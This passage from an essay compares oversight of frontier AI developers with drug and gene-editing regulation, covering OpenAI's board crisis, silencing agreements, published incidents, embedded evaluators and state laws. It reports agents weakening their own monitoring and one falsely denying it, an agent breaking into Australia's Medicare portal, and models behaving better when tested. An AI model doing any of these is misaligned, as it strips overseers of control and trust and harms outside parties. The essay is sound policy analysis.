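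OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but they had to reverse the decision within four days. The charter did not protect them against staff leaving. Employees expected to sell some of their financial interest in the company in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could offer the employees jobs continuing the same work.

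The board also lost because it explained almost nothing, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said six months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by pointing to the review. If Toner's account is right, the directors had a serious complaint that they could have made public on the first day.

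The episode supports critics of financial incentives more than critics of founder control, because Altman had no special votes to protect him. It also counts against the idea that expert investors keep companies careful. Microsoft understood the technology as well as any investor could, yet it helped settle who would run OpenAI months before anyone had examined the complaint. Loyalty also mattered, and nobody can say how many employees would have signed the letter if they had no shares to sell.

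No comparable public fight has tested Anthropic's trust. But Altman, a founder of OpenAI, was brought back by his allies and by employees with a stake in the company. At Anthropic, founders and employees acting together would have a legal way to override the trust, which is meant to restrain them.

### What outsiders have learned, and when

Employees are often the first to know of a problem, and for years OpenAI made it financially risky for them to speak out. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his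 signature that contained it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the agreements.

That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, and it promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. Theranos threatened Erika Cheung over her non-disclosure agreement. In both cases, the company could use an agreement to buy or compel silence without hiding any documents.

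People leaving in 2026 have spoken more freely. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. In October, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, from Digital Market Reports, said that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. A resignation shows that an informed person was alarmed enough to give up a very good job. But it seldom gives outsiders anything they can check, and colleagues who disagree have no reason to announce that they are staying.

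OpenAI has also published incidents itself. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the cases dated from May or June. Days later the company described two more recent ones, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

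Few drug companies volunteer as much about products that have injured nobody as OpenAI does about its agents. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and how to describe them, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how often its agents misbehave. That number also shouldn't make OpenAI look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

In the most serious known case, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of about three months was longer than the public waited to hear of any of the four American trial deaths described earlier, and here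 the system's owner was the one left uninformed. In a gene-editing trial, the hospital treating the patient would have known at once.

Investors do not always get reliable information either. In October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Going public should help with such errors, since Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts every year and can be sued if it misleads shareholders. As Sarepta showed, the rules do less for harms that barely affect the share price. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, a minor break-in at a foreign health agency might well count as immaterial.

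### Evaluators, reports and audits

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each group publishes independently within an agreed scope, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

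This goes well beyond what outsiders had before. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it relied on internal documents the company chose to share, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight".

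Unlike FDA reviewers, METR can publish what it finds. But the FDA has a legal right to the information it reviews and can stop a trial, while METR needs a company's invitation and can only write a report. A company could end the arrangement if the findings became embarrassing, though ending it would attract press coverage.

Anthropic took bank examiners as its model, but bank examiners are government officials. The comparison would hold if a law gave evaluators their access and the power to act on what they found.

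The companies have a fair reason to limit access, because someone who can see a model's inner workings could leak them. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. It has also outlined the questions outside investigators of an AI incident should ask and the access they would need. The NTSB could reconstruct the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg to a tenth of a second because federal law lets it investigate, but nobody has that authority for an incident like the Medicare break-in.

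State laws are beginning to fill the gap. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe most of the rules that follow.

| | Gene-editing trial in the US | Frontier AI model in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before first use | The FDA has 30 days to object | None |
| Published safety plan | Not required | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 |
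| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 7 or 15 days, to the FDA | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |
| Independent audit | FDA inspections | Every year in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Power to stop | Clinical hold | No standing power at any agency |

The deadlines are similar, but very different events trigger them. A single unexpected liver injury that the treatment may have caused is enough to trigger the FDA's deadline. Under California's law, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also qualifies, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified. The incident in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring might have, depending on how the company judged the risk. The developer makes that judgement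 first, as a gene-editing company does after a death in a trial. California also keeps the reports confidential, as the FDA does, and plans to publish only anonymous summaries.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. The publicity would hurt more than the fine. Illinois's audits may prove the most useful of these rules, since an auditor can find what a company did not think worth reporting. But the audits are annual and do not have to come before a release, and developers now release new models several times a year.

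The Federal Trade Commission can act after the fact. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. Axios then reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that it was also demanding testimony. Subpoenas can force companies to hand over information they would not volunteer, and the conviction of Uber's Joe Sullivan shows the risk of hiding things from the FTC. But the agency mainly considers whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, so a company that described a dangerous model honestly might have little to fear from it.

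Nobody in the US has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. Defenders of the drug approval system predict trouble in industries without such a requirement, and frontier AI has had some. But the prediction is hard to test because no country has a regulated frontier AI industry to compare with the US one.

### The companies' case, and where the comparison fails

The companies argue that releasing models in stages is a safety measure because it reveals faults while models are still weak enough for them to be survivable. They also argue that if a careful developer stops, a careless one will take the lead. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down on its own, and believes it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

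AI developers face a competitive pressure that is mostly absent from the gene-editing debate. When the FDA requires another animal study, it requires the same of every company with a similar product, so no company loses its place by being cautious. An AI developer that chooses to delay a model is the only one held back. The argument that delay means falling behind is also convenient for developers, since it can justify nearly any release. It supports rules that bind everyone better than it supports leaving each company to decide.

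Anthropic's founders can also argue that their votes protect safety, because a company whose shareholders could replace the board would find it harder to give up revenue. Broughman and Wansley's account of risk-seeking investors gives some support to this argument. But whether the votes protect safety depends entirely on how the founders use them, and Theranos shows that a founder with a mission and control of the company can still have bad judgement.

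AI also differs from medicine in some ways. A trial volunteer consents to a risk that falls mostly on them. Nobody at Medicare had agreed to take part in anything, and the people a powerful model might harm may never have used it. The case for outside review is therefore stronger for AI than for gene editing. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, which no doctor can do with a gene edit. A company as rich as Anthropic could also pay for much larger harms than a gene-editing startup could, though not for a catastrophe.

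Deciding what a regulator would approve is harder. A phase 3 trial measures an agreed result over an agreed time, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model that people will use for millions of purposes. If a model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks would miss it about 90% of the time. If customers gave that model 100 million tasks a day, it would cause about 100 such harms each day.

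AI developers can run enough tests to detect rare failures, because software tests are cheap. A developer that ran three million tasks without a failure could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in a million. No drug company could enrol that many patients. But the calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. Customers invent uses that the testers never imagined, attackers deliberately look for weak points, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. An agency that had to approve models today would mostly be relying on the developer's own tests, with no accepted standard for deciding which models fail.
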